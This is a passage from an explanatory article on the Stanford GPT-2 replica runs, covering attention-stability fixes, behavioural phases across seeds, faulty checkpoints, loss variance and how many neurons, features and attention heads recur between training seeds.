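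The most common architectural fix is QK-Norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard size before the dot product. In the earlier example, where all 64 entries of both vectors are 32, it would turn every entry into 1. The dot product would be 64 instead of 65,536, and the scaled score would be 8. No pair of vectors could score higher, although models usually also learn a multiplier for each entry, which can raise the limit. TransformerLens' code shows that the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI instead rescale the queries of all heads together, and likewise the keys, so one head can still have larger vectors than another.

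Another method, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce a head's queries and keys when the largest score in that head exceeds a threshold. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used it in 2025, with a threshold of 100, to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The attention formula stays the same, so the finished model doesn't need a special setting like the one in the replicas.

Stanford researchers had a related problem when they trained a much larger model. Marin, an open language-model project that uses Levanter, the successor to the Mistral code, trained a model with 32 billion parameters. The team started with a design like Meta's Llama models, without QK-Norm, because its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable that way. The new run had many more sudden jumps in the loss (loss spikes) than the 8-billion model. The loss recovered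 quickly each time, and outside advisers disagreed about whether the spikes were a serious problem.

The Marin team first tried to limit the size of the weight updates. The gradient norm was usually about 0.2, and much larger norms often came shortly before a spike, so around step 56,400 the team lowered the maximum from 1 to 0.2. Around step 72,200 it began shrinking any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average, and it also tried skipping such updates. These measures made the spikes milder but didn't stop them. By step 80,000 the team could no longer keep the run stable, possibly in part because it had accidentally switched off one of the filters a few thousand steps earlier. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal state helped for only a few thousand steps. A different optimizer, Muon, also failed, though the team had not tuned it thoroughly.

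Marin then switched to the design of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba. It started from the weights at step 80,000, kept the model's dimensions and added only QK-Norm. The loss rose at first because the heads had learned to work with vectors of different lengths, but it recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps. The spikes disappeared, and the model trained on another 2.7 trillion tokens before the final phase.

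These spikes had a different cause from the 2021 overflow, because Marin trained on Google's TPU chips in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose range extends far beyond 65,504. The main evidence that attention was responsible is that the spikes stopped after Marin changed it. Marin also started a new 1,000-step learning-rate warm-up at the switch, which could have stabilized the run for a while. But the warm-up is unlikely to explain 80,000 steps without a spike, especially since earlier attempts to restart the run had failed within a few thousand steps.

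Marin concluded that it should have tested QK-Norm earlier, but not that every large model needs it. Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so better settings might also have kept the 32-billion-parameter run stable.

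## How differently do the runs behave, and which checkpoints are outliers?

On average, replicas of the same size predict words in almost the same way, and their predictions go through the same phases during training. They differ more on individual tests, such as a test of one point of grammar. Researchers have also reported one faulty checkpoint in beren and a problem with arwen, both medium runs.

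### Comparing the models with simple statistics

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) asked how well simple statistics explain the probabilities that language models give to words. Their sample of over 1,400 checkpoints includes eight replicas, four of each size, at 19 steps from 0 to 400,000. They left out alias and arwen, the two runs with seed 21, because of the problem with arwen. Most of the steps are about double the previous one (1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on), so the study can show only roughly when a change happened.

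The test words came from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Michaelov and colleagues picked one word at random from each sentence, always the fifth or later, and recorded the probability each model gave it based on the preceding words. The main analysis used 77,999 words. The sentences are not in the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them whole.

The study compared these probabilities with n-gram probabilities, which predict a word from only the *n* − 1 words before it, by counting. For example, the 5-gram probability of "mat" after "the cat sat on the" is

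count("cat sat on the mat") / count("cat sat on the").

The counts for the replicas came from OpenWebText. If the five-word sequence never occurs there, the method drops its first word, repeats the calculation with the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by 0.4. The unigram (1-gram) probability measures only how common the word is, regardless of context.

The other statistic was semantic similarity, which Michaelov and colleagues measured as the cosine similarity between the test word's vector and the average vector of the preceding words. They used ready-made word vectors, which are similar for words with related meanings, so "nurse" would normally score higher in a sentence about a hospital than in one about football.

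### Three phases of learning

Early in training, the models' log-probabilities correlate most strongly with word frequency. The correlation with 2-grams peaks later, followed by 3-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer sequences rises, the correlation with shorter ones falls, and it falls further in larger models.

These statistics overlap, since a common word also tends to have a high 5-gram probability. To separate them, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a linear regression at every checkpoint:

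log *p*(word) ≈ *b*₁ × log unigram probability + *b*₂ × log 5-gram probability + *b*₃ × semantic similarity

They put all the variables on the same scale, so the size of each coefficient indicates how much the predictions depend on that statistic when the other two stay fixed. The coefficients change in three phases:

1. The unigram coefficient rises steeply from about zero, and the similarity coefficient rises too. The 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero.
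2. The unigram coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply.
3. The changes slow down and the coefficients begin to settle.

The models first learn which words are common, and then which words follow which. Even late in training, they still give common words more probability than the 5-gram statistics justify.

At the peak of the frequency effect, the three statistics together explain between 86 and 98 percent of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The share then drops, but from step 40 onwards it is at least half in every replica the study examined. The drop means that the predictions increasingly depend on something other than these three statistics, not that the model is worse.

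The phases come in the same order in every model, but their timing varies with size. Larger Pythia models generally enter each phase earlier than smaller ones, whereas the medium replicas enter each phase later than the small replicas. Michaelov and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Stanford's division of attention scores by layer number may contribute, because the divisor reaches 24 in the medium model and only 12 in the small one. A lower learning rate for the medium runs would also delay the phases. Two model sizes are too few to tell which explanation is right, or whether size itself matters.

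The timing also seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of text. Pythia models process about four times as many tokens per step as the replicas, but the models trained on OpenWebText generally entered the phases in fewer steps. This affects predictions about the replicas that are based on Pythia. For example, the estimate that heads attending to the previous token will appear at step 4,000 assumes that the amount of text determines the timing. If these heads follow the same pattern as the phases, they could appear by step 1,000 or earlier.

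### How close the seeds are

The curves for different seeds are so similar that the confidence intervals in the study's graphs are mostly too narrow to see. This is good evidence that a new seed does not change the general course of learning, but weaker evidence that two runs agree on individual words. If the three statistics explain 60 percent of the variance in each of two runs, and the remaining 40 percent is unrelated between them, the runs' log-probabilities correlate at only 0.6.

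Michaelov and colleagues tested word-by-word agreement directly in 18 smaller-scale runs of their own. They trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models on OpenWebText for 4,000 steps, with six seeds for each architecture. Unlike transformers, Mamba and RWKV don't use attention. From step 80 onwards, the models' log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher at every step, across seeds and even across architectures.

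The replicas' predictions probably agree about as closely, at least early in training. However, a Mamba model has no attention heads to match a transformer's, so close agreement in predictions is weak evidence that two models have the same parts. It is evidence for what Gurnee and colleagues call functional universality, and the other kinds of universality need separate tests.

Averages over thousands of words can also hide differences in single abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) identifies the first checkpoint at which the correct answer to a prompt becomes a Pythia model's most probable continuation. Across the ten seeds of each size, the same ability emerged at different points in training, although larger models acquired abilities earlier on average. A small difference between two runs can shift that point by many steps if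 the correct answer's probability rises slowly past that of a wrong answer.

### Grammar and features across the checkpoints

Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, tested all five small replicas, from alias to expanse, along with Pythia and OLMo models. One table lists GPT-2 with 32 layers and a width of 2,560, which is wrong for both replica sizes. The table cites BioMedLM, Stanford's later biomedical model, so the numbers probably describe that model. The run names and training corpus make it clear that the tested models are the Stanford replicas. The paper also states that only the small runs have intermediate checkpoints, but the medium runs have them too.

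The grammar test has 32 short prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect ending. For example, a model should give "books." a higher probability than "book." after "I love". The full stop matters because "I love book" could continue correctly, as in "I love book clubs".

In every seed, the preference for correct endings changed little before about 100 million tokens (about step 190), grew until about 10 billion (about step 19,000), and was nearly stable after that. Growth levelled off shortly after the end of the first pass through OpenWebText, so the later passes seem to have done little to improve this kind of grammar. These three phases are similar in general shape to those Michaelov and colleagues describe, but they are not the same phases.

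Battlestar, caprica and darkmatter failed a verb test that alias and expanse passed, so whether GPT-2 small appears to learn the verb rule depends on which run is tested. This single item does not show that three of the runs are worse at grammar, because the ranking of two endings with nearly equal probabilities can easily change from one run to another. All five runs passed the noun test shown next to the verb test, and all five did poorly on "This book is", where they give "my" a higher probability than "mine".

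Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also asked the models to pick the three most different words from a list of ten. Of the 120 possible sets of three, the ten most varied received about 10/120 of the total probability, the share expected by chance, at both the start and the end of training. The models became more likely to repeat words from the list but did not come to favour the most varied sets.

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on successive checkpoints, starting each autoencoder from the previous one's weights so that they could follow the same feature through training. Their main results come from Pythia, but they repeated the analysis on alias and arwen. Features that respond to one particular token exist before any training, while those that respond to a group of related words form gradually. A feature's direction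 often keeps changing after its meaning has settled, so a direction taken from one checkpoint may not work well in another, even if the feature still exists.

### How much the loss varies

Loss is a simpler measure of the difference between seeds. Several studies of models about the size of the replicas report the difference in loss, or figures from which it is easy to calculate.

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas trained a GPT-2-style model with 163 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Three seeds gave test losses of 3.692, 3.673 and 3.654. Repeating the first run with the same seed, on a different machine more than a month later, gave exactly the same weights, so the differences come from the seed.

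In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Oskin trained eight models similar in design to GPT-2 small on one pass through OpenWebText. Five trained properly and reached perplexities between 19.00 and 19.65. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) covers a larger model trained on much less text. *SPICE* (2026) cites results from Cagnasso and colleagues for 134-million-parameter models.

| Source | Model | Runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
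|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 163M parameters | 3 | 0.019 |
| Oskin, successful runs only | GPT-2 small design | 5 | 0.014 |
| Cagnasso and colleagues, cited in *SPICE* | 134M parameters | 4 | at most 0.011 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300M parameters | 5 | 0.008 |

The first two values were calculated from the published losses and perplexities, using the usual formula for small samples. A loss difference of 0.015 changes perplexity by 1.5 percent, for example from 20 to 20.3. Healthy replicas of the same size probably differ by about this much, although they trained for far longer than any of these models.

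Training settings can affect the loss more than the seed does. In Thomas's experiments, changing the learning rate and its schedule lowered the loss by 0.09, several times the spread between seeds. So unless a difference in loss between a replica and OpenAI's GPT-2 is very small, it is more likely to come from the data or the settings than from chance.

Thomas also varied the starting weights and the training randomness separately, with three runs each. The post reports standard deviations that are too high for both, because Thomas did not divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs. The corrected values are about 0.009 when only the starting weights vary and 0.006 when only the training randomness varies. Thomas concluded that the starting weights matter more, but three runs each are too few to tell these values apart.

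In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation was 0.0076 with only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 with only the data order varied, and 0.0082 with both. Either source alone produced nearly as much spread as both together. The replicas probably vary in both, but this may not matter much for the loss.

### The faulty run and the faulty checkpoint

Michaelov and colleagues excluded seed 21 because of what they call "a known issue" with arwen. They cite a question that Hawkins posted on the project's GitHub page in 2023, titled "arwen is checkpoint progression outlier?" The title suggests that arwen changes over its checkpoints differently from the other medium runs, but their paper does not describe the fault. It also reports no fault in alias, which they presumably left out to have the same four seeds in both sizes.

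Arwen's problem does not affect every measurement. Xu and colleagues found that features in one of its layers developed much as they did in Pythia.

Xu and colleagues found that at some early checkpoints of the alias run, the activation vectors for unrelated pieces of text all pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. They call this "feature collapse". It disrupted their measure of feature formation, which is the average similarity among the inputs that activate a feature most, minus the average similarity among random inputs. If random inputs already have a similarity of 0.99, the result can't exceed 0.01, however well the feature has formed.

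The collapse does not necessarily mean that the model lost information. If two perpendicular vectors of length 1 both gain the same component of length 10 at right angles to them, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.99, but the difference between them stays the same. Xu and colleagues tested no other small replica, so the collapse may also occur in the other four. The collapse happened very early, and they could track features normally afterwards.

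The clearest outlier is beren at step 256,000. In the study by Michaelov and colleagues, this checkpoint caused the wide confidence interval for the medium models near the end of training. They do not say what is wrong with it. The file may be damaged or mislabelled, or the model may have gone through a brief disturbance in training. Comparing it with the checkpoints at steps 255,000 and 257,000 would help, since a disturbance is probably the cause if those are also unusual, and a faulty file is more likely if they are normal. The public training logs can also show whether the loss jumped at that point.

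There may be more outliers, because Michaelov and colleagues examined only 19 of the roughly 609 checkpoints in each run they studied, and none from the alias or arwen runs.

### Why the five runs are not five equal samples

Averages and confidence intervals over seeds assume that every run is an equally valid result of the same training procedure. With so few runs, one outlier can distort both badly. If a measure is 0.60 in three runs and 0.20 in a fourth, the mean is 0.50, which matches none of the runs, and the 95 percent confidence interval goes from about 0.18 to 0.82. The median is still 0.60. Plotting each run separately makes the outlier easy to see.

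A faulty run can also distort comparisons between runs. Five runs form ten pairs, and arwen is in four of them. If a study matches the neurons of one run with those of the other four, a fault in that one run affects every comparison. A researcher who needs only one run per size may well choose the runs whose names start with a, as Xu and colleagues did, but arwen has a known problem and alias collapsed early. Battlestar or celebrimbor would be a safer default.

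Whether to exclude a faulty run depends on the research question and on where the fault arose. A damaged file is not evidence of how GPT-2 learns, so there is no reason to keep it. A run that went wrong during training is a real result of the procedure, and leaving it out makes training look more reliable than it was. Researchers studying what a well-trained GPT-2 contains can still reasonably exclude such a run, but they should choose the criterion for exclusion before they see the results.

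In Oskin's experiment, five runs succeeded and three failed, with perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. All eight had the same settings and differed only in their starting weights and data order. Oskin sorted the runs by quality before measuring how easy they were to interpret. On one measure, how well a neuron's weights predict which inputs activate it, the failed runs scored between 41 and 49 and the successful ones between 34 and 38. This made the failed runs look easier to interpret, but their early layers used far fewer independent directions. A researcher who did not check the loss could have chosen a failed run as the best example of an interpretable model.

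The failure rate of three in eight does not apply to the replicas, because Oskin used much smaller batches and a somewhat different design. Stanford CRFM reported that all ten of its runs converged, though it warned of possible flaws in runs with low loss scales. A reasonable precaution is to measure every checkpoint's loss on the same text before using the checkpoint, and to report results for the medium runs with and without arwen.

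## How many neurons recur from one seed to another?

Gurnee and colleagues found that, by the main measure in use, only about 1 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4 percent of those in GPT-2 small recur in the other replicas of the same size. Both figures depend heavily on how similar two neurons have to be to count as a match. The runs may still have learned the same things, because two networks can hold the same information but divide it among their neurons differently.

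### Finding a neuron's counterpart

For each size, Gurnee and colleagues chose one run as the reference, arwen for medium and alias for small, and searched the other four runs for a counterpart to each of its neurons. They compared how the neurons behave on the same text because neurons can't be matched by number. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what a model computes, so there is no reason to expect neuron 100 in one run to resemble neuron 100 in another.

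The text was 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, books, code and medical abstracts. Every model read it in pieces of 512 tokens. For a neuron *i* in the reference run and a neuron *j* in another run, they computed the Pearson correlation of the activations:

ρ(*i*, *j*) = mean of (*a*ᵢ − μᵢ)(*a*ⱼ − μⱼ) / (σᵢ σⱼ)

Here *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the two neurons' activations on a token, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation over all tokens. A correlation of 1 means the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron with every neuron in every layer of the other runs and kept the highest correlation from each run. For GPT-2 medium, this meant comparing 98,304 neurons with 393,216 others, or about 39 billion pairs.

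### Why the search needs a baseline

The best match out of 98,304 candidates will always look fairly good, mainly because the neurons in a layer share broad patterns. If many of them respond more strongly near the start of a text, for example, a neuron with the same tendency will correlate to some extent with almost any combination of them. Coincidence contributes less, since it produces only tiny correlations over 100 million tokens.

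Gurnee and colleagues measured this effect by scrambling the other run's neurons. They multiplied each layer's activations by a square matrix of random numbers, which is roughly a random rotation. This produces as many columns as the layer has neurons, each a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The mixing can be undone, so no information is lost, but the information is no longer divided up the way the network learned to divide it. If a neuron in arwen matches one of these mixtures as well as it matches any real neuron in beren, then beren has no neuron that specialises in the same thing, even if the information is there.

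The score of a neuron, its excess correlation, is the difference between the two matches, averaged over the other four runs:

excess(*i*) = mean over runs of [best ρ with a real neuron − best ρ with a random mixture]

For a made-up neuron in arwen, the calculation could look like this:

| Run | Best real neuron | Best random mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| beren | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| celebrimbor | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
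| durin | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| eowyn | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this one would qualify. Because the score is an average, a neuron could also qualify without a counterpart in every run. For example, differences of 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0 average 0.56. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Among arwen's universal neurons, the correlation with the best match is on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar run than in the least similar one. Among all neurons, the average gap is 0.049.

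### Running sums instead of stored activations

According to Gurnee and colleagues, storing the activations of two models over 100 million tokens would take 36 petabytes. This is probably a slip for terabytes. At two bytes per activation, the total for two medium models is

2 × 98,304 × 100,000,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 39 trillion bytes,

which is 39 terabytes, or about 36 if one counts in powers of 1,024. That is still far too much to handle comfortably, so they used a form of the correlation that needs only sums:

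ρ = (*n*Σ*xy* − Σ*x* Σ*y*) / √[(*n*Σ*x*² − (Σ*x*)²)(*n*Σ*y*² − (Σ*y*)²)]

Here *x* and *y* are the two neurons' activations and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose that one neuron has activations of 0, 0, 4 and 0 on four tokens, and another has 0, 1, 5 and 0. The sums are Σ*x* = 4, Σ*y* = 6, Σ*x*² = 16, Σ*y*² = 26 and Σ*xy* = 20. The correlation is then

(80 − 24) / √(48 × 68) ≈ 0.98.

A program can process the text in batches, add each batch to the sums and discard the activations. It has to keep only one large table, which holds Σ*xy* for every pair of neurons. For two medium models, the table has 9.7 billion entries and takes up about 39 gigabytes at four bytes each, however long the text is.

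### The results

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to both sizes of replica and to five seeds of Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small.

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (arwen) | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT-2 small (alias) | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

The paper gives the share for GPT-2 medium as 1.23 percent, but 1,253 out of 98,304 is 1.27 percent. The counts in the other two rows follow from the published percentages.

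The number of distinct functions that recur is probably lower than the number of universal neurons. The method allows several neurons in arwen to match the same neuron in beren, and Gurnee and colleagues found that many universal neurons have near duplicates in the same model, which activate on the same inputs.

A neuron's best match usually lies at a similar depth in the other run, which suggests that layers at the same depth do similar work in every run. Larger models would therefore need less computation if each layer were compared only with the same layer and its direct neighbours in the other run. In a 24-layer model, this would leave about 12 percent of the pairs.

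### How universal neurons differ from the rest

Gurnee and colleagues also found that, compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons tend to have large input and output weights. Weight decay penalises large weights throughout training, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful to the model. Universal neurons also tend to have a strongly negative input bias, which keeps them off most of the time, but they often activate strongly when they do switch on.

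Universal neurons also differ from the others in the distribution of their pre-activations, the values fed into the GeLU function. In most non-universal neurons this distribution is roughly normal, with a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, of about 3. In universal neurons both are much higher, as one would expect if each neuron detects a single, fairly rare property of the text. As an extreme example, a neuron whose pre-activation had one value on 99 percent of tokens and a higher one on the remaining 1 percent would have a skew of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98.

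Neurons at the other extreme are on for most tokens. Almost all of them have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. They are mostly in the first quarter of the network and have low excess correlations. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they could not fully explain.

Some of the contrast may come from how the score works. A random mixture of thousands of neurons tends to be roughly normally distributed, and a normally distributed variable can't correlate strongly with a neuron that is nearly always off. For the neuron in the example above, the highest possible correlation is about 0.27, so its baseline is low and its excess can be high. A neuron with a normal-looking distribution can have a much higher baseline, and if the baseline exceeds 0.5, the neuron can't count as universal even if every other run contains a perfect copy of it. The matches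 for rarely active neurons are still real, since an excess above 0.5 requires an even higher correlation with actual neurons. But the score may miss some frequently active neurons that also recur.

### The choice of threshold

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested how much the choice matters in the five small replicas. At step 300,000, three quarters of the way through training, they found:

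| Threshold | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.33% |
| 0.5 | 5.71% |
| 0.6 | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share of universal neurons by almost five. About as many neurons score between 0.4 and 0.5 as above 0.5, so there is no sign of a gap separating universal neurons from the rest. It is safer to treat universality as a matter of degree. The 1 to 5 percent of neurons reported as universal are those that pass one particular test, and a slightly different test would have given 2 or 11 percent for the small model.

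The 5.71 percent is higher than the 4.16 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found for the same model size with the same threshold. Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of runs separately instead of averaging over four. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 averages 0.45 and fails Gurnee's test, but counts as universal in one of the four pairs. Scoring by pairs probably raises the total, because more neurons lie just below the threshold than just above it. Nandan and colleagues also used only 5 million tokens and a checkpoint from before the end of training, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

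### Why GPT-2 small has more universal neurons

The share of universal neurons is more than three times as high in GPT-2 small as in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but say the question remains open until there are more seeds of larger models. They mention a related finding by OpenAI researchers, who found fewer neurons they could explain well in larger models.

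Their own result for Pythia-160M does not fit this explanation. The model has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third as many universal neurons, so size can't be the only cause. Unlike the replicas, Pythia-160M trained on the Pile instead of OpenWebText, without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), and with a different way of representing token positions. Any of these differences could have lowered its share of universal neurons.

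The two replica sizes don't differ in any of these ways, since they trained on the same data with the same dropout rate. The gap between them could come from the size itself, the learning rate if it differed, or Stanford's division of attention scores by layer number, which reaches larger divisors in the medium model because it has more layers. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with similar weights. If several neurons behave almost identically, each can match the same neuron in another run, so this redundancy could explain part of the gap. The gap could also come from a poor choice of reference run for GPT-2 medium.

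### Arwen as the reference run

All of Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons between medium runs involved arwen, which Michaelov and colleagues later excluded from their own study because of a known issue. The main result on universal neurons therefore depends on a run with a suspected fault.

A fault in arwen would most likely lower the number of matches. If training went wrong and arwen developed unusual neurons, they would lack counterparts in the other runs. The share of universal neurons among healthy medium runs would then be higher than 1.27 percent. A fault is much less likely to create matches, because the 1,253 neurons that passed the test activate on much the same inputs as neurons in four other runs, and those runs would need to have the same fault.

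In alias and Pythia-160M, too, only a small minority of neurons are universal, and they have largely the same statistical properties as those in arwen. Gurnee and colleagues also examined how neurons' output weights affect next-token prediction in all five medium runs, and the statistics changed with depth in nearly the same way in every run, including arwen. The exact share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium is the least certain part of the result. Repeating the calculation with celebrimbor as the reference and arwen left out would show whether the gap between the two sizes is real.

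### Similar predictions, different neurons

The low shares are compatible with the finding that different seeds predict words in almost the same way. Similar predictions are a case of functional universality, while the search for recurring neurons tests implementation universality, and networks can agree in one sense without agreeing in another. For example, two transformers can both sort strings correctly but use different sorting algorithms.

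Gurnee and colleagues point out that a universal neuron is the last part of a small subnetwork, which includes everything that feeds into the neuron. If the neurons in two runs activate on the same inputs, their subnetworks compute nearly the same function. The subnetworks may compute it in different ways, though, and correlating the neurons' activations can't show whether they do. To show that the algorithm is also the same, researchers would have to compare the weights that lead to the two neurons.

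### How runs can share features without sharing neurons

Suppose that two runs both represent the same four unrelated features with equal strength. In the first run, each feature has its own neuron. In the second, there are also four neurons, but each responds to an equal mixture of all four features, with a different pattern of plus and minus signs. If one ignores the GeLU function for simplicity, adding and subtracting the second run's activations recovers every feature exactly, so the two runs contain the same information. Yet the best correlation between a neuron in the first run and one in the second is only

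1/√4 = 0.5.

With 16 features spread over 16 neurons, it falls to 0.25. Two features shared between two neurons give only 0.71, and subtracting a baseline of 0.25 would leave an excess of 0.46, just below the threshold.

Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the text. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and so has to combine them. There are many ways to combine them, and two training runs need not end up with the same one.

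Gurnee and colleagues review earlier research on this question, mostly on vision models, and describe its conclusions as mixed. Some studies found very little similarity between networks with different starting weights. Others found that networks learn the same subspaces but with different axes, or that a linear map could connect the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the axes affect comparisons of single neurons but not comparisons of subspaces.

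### Shared features in sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for shared content in mixed neurons. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares autoencoders from models of different sizes or versions, including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. It pairs features that activate on the same tokens, then tests whether the paired features have a similar geometric arrangement in both models, using measures that ignore rotation.

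One of the measures, SVCCA, finds the directions in two sets of vectors that line up best and averages their correlations. For a middle layer of each of the two Gemma-2 models, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are well above chance, but the overall spaces are more similar than the distances between the features within them. Groups of features about one topic also lined up. In one comparison of the two Pythia models, 24 features related to emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairing. But in one pair of Gemma models, features for countries were not significantly more similar than chance.

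These scores apply only to a selected subset of each model's features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that respond to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens share no keyword, and pairs in which several features matched the same one. Typically about 20 percent remained. The geometric test is separate from this selection, so being selected doesn't guarantee a high score, but the test provides no evidence that the other roughly 80 percent of features have counterparts.

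The autoencoders are another source of differences. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the autoencoder's seed. With 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between seeds. They conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

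The more recent *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found higher agreement and a likely reason for the disagreement. The team trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of a single GPT-2 model. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other autoencoders. Most features recurred in either nearly every autoencoder or almost none.

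Removing some of the recurring features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to superficial properties, such as a fragment of a word. Together, though, they covered nearly the same subspace in every autoencoder, even though their individual directions differed, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as different choices of axes within a shared region, much like the runs in the four-feature example.

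None of these studies compared language models that differ only in their seed. The replicas are well suited to this comparison, but researchers would first have to account for the autoencoder's own randomness. They could train several autoencoders on each replica, keep only the features that recur among them, and then match these features between replicas. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that the first two steps are feasible. They built new autoencoders from recurring features, which after brief further training reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

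### Attention heads and circuits

Researchers have compared the replicas' neurons much more thoroughly than their attention heads. No published study appears to have traced a circuit through all five runs of either size or matched their heads systematically. A remark in an appendix to *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. The paper examines a head in OpenAI's GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of a word if the model is already predicting it and the word appeared earlier in the text. According to the remark, the strongest heads of this general kind that the team found were in GPT-2 small and the Stanford models. The remark doesn't specify which runs the team examined or where in the models the heads were.

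*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* is the best substitute, because it includes five newly trained models with the design of GPT-2 small. These were trained on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, about as many as in one pass through the replicas' training data. The researchers also trained 50 copies each of many smaller models. They ran 100 prompts through every copy and recorded how strongly each head attended to each token. For each head, they then found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy and averaged these similarities to get a stability score.

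Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Longer prompts lowered the scores. When the researchers allowed matches in any layer, the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, as it is for neurons.

The scores are not comparable with excess correlations, because they are raw similarities with no random baseline subtracted. The study also found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. A head that resembles the rest of its layer is easy to match in another copy. The high scores in early and late layers may therefore partly reflect interchangeable heads, and the lower scores in the middle layers may exaggerate how much less stable those heads are.

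Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer with a different form of weight decay, made the heads in the deeper models noticeably more stable across seeds but barely changed the models' perplexity. So the number of parts that recur depends on how the models are trained as well as on chance. The residual stream was more similar between copies than the heads that write to it. Like the autoencoder results, this suggests that runs differ less in what information they contain than in which part supplies it.

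Studies of particular types of attention head give similar results. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) examined four seeds of a very small two-layer model with no neurons. Two seeds had one induction head and one head that attends to the previous token, and the other two seeds had two of each. In Trott's study of Pythia-14M, the heads that attend to the previous token appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others.

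Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, also studied four seeds of the same small design. They measured how sensitive each head is to different predictions and drew a map for each seed, placing tokens that affect the heads in similar ways close together. Types of token, such as numbers and word endings, appeared in similar places on all four maps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single direction accounts for 95 percent of the variation shown in the main run's map. The maps could look alike mainly because the seeds agree on that direction.

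Researchers have reproduced circuits with several types of attention head in other models, but not across seeds. One of the best-known circuits in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Paul arrived, Paul gave the keys to" with the name that appears only once. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced it in a larger GPT-2 model and found that about 78 percent of its heads also take part in a different task involving the colours of objects. This makes it less likely that the circuit is an accident of one training run. However, OpenAI trained both models, so the result doesn't show how often a new seed of GPT-2 small would develop the same circuit. Running the same sentences through the five small replicas would test this directly.

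## What do the recurring neurons do?

Many of the recurring neurons respond to something simple, such as a particular word, the previous token or a topic. In the later layers, almost all of them raise or lower the probability of a recognisable group of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that change the model's confidence and neurons that switch attention heads off. They tested these two kinds in only one or two replicas, so it is less certain that these neurons recur across seeds.

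### Families of neurons

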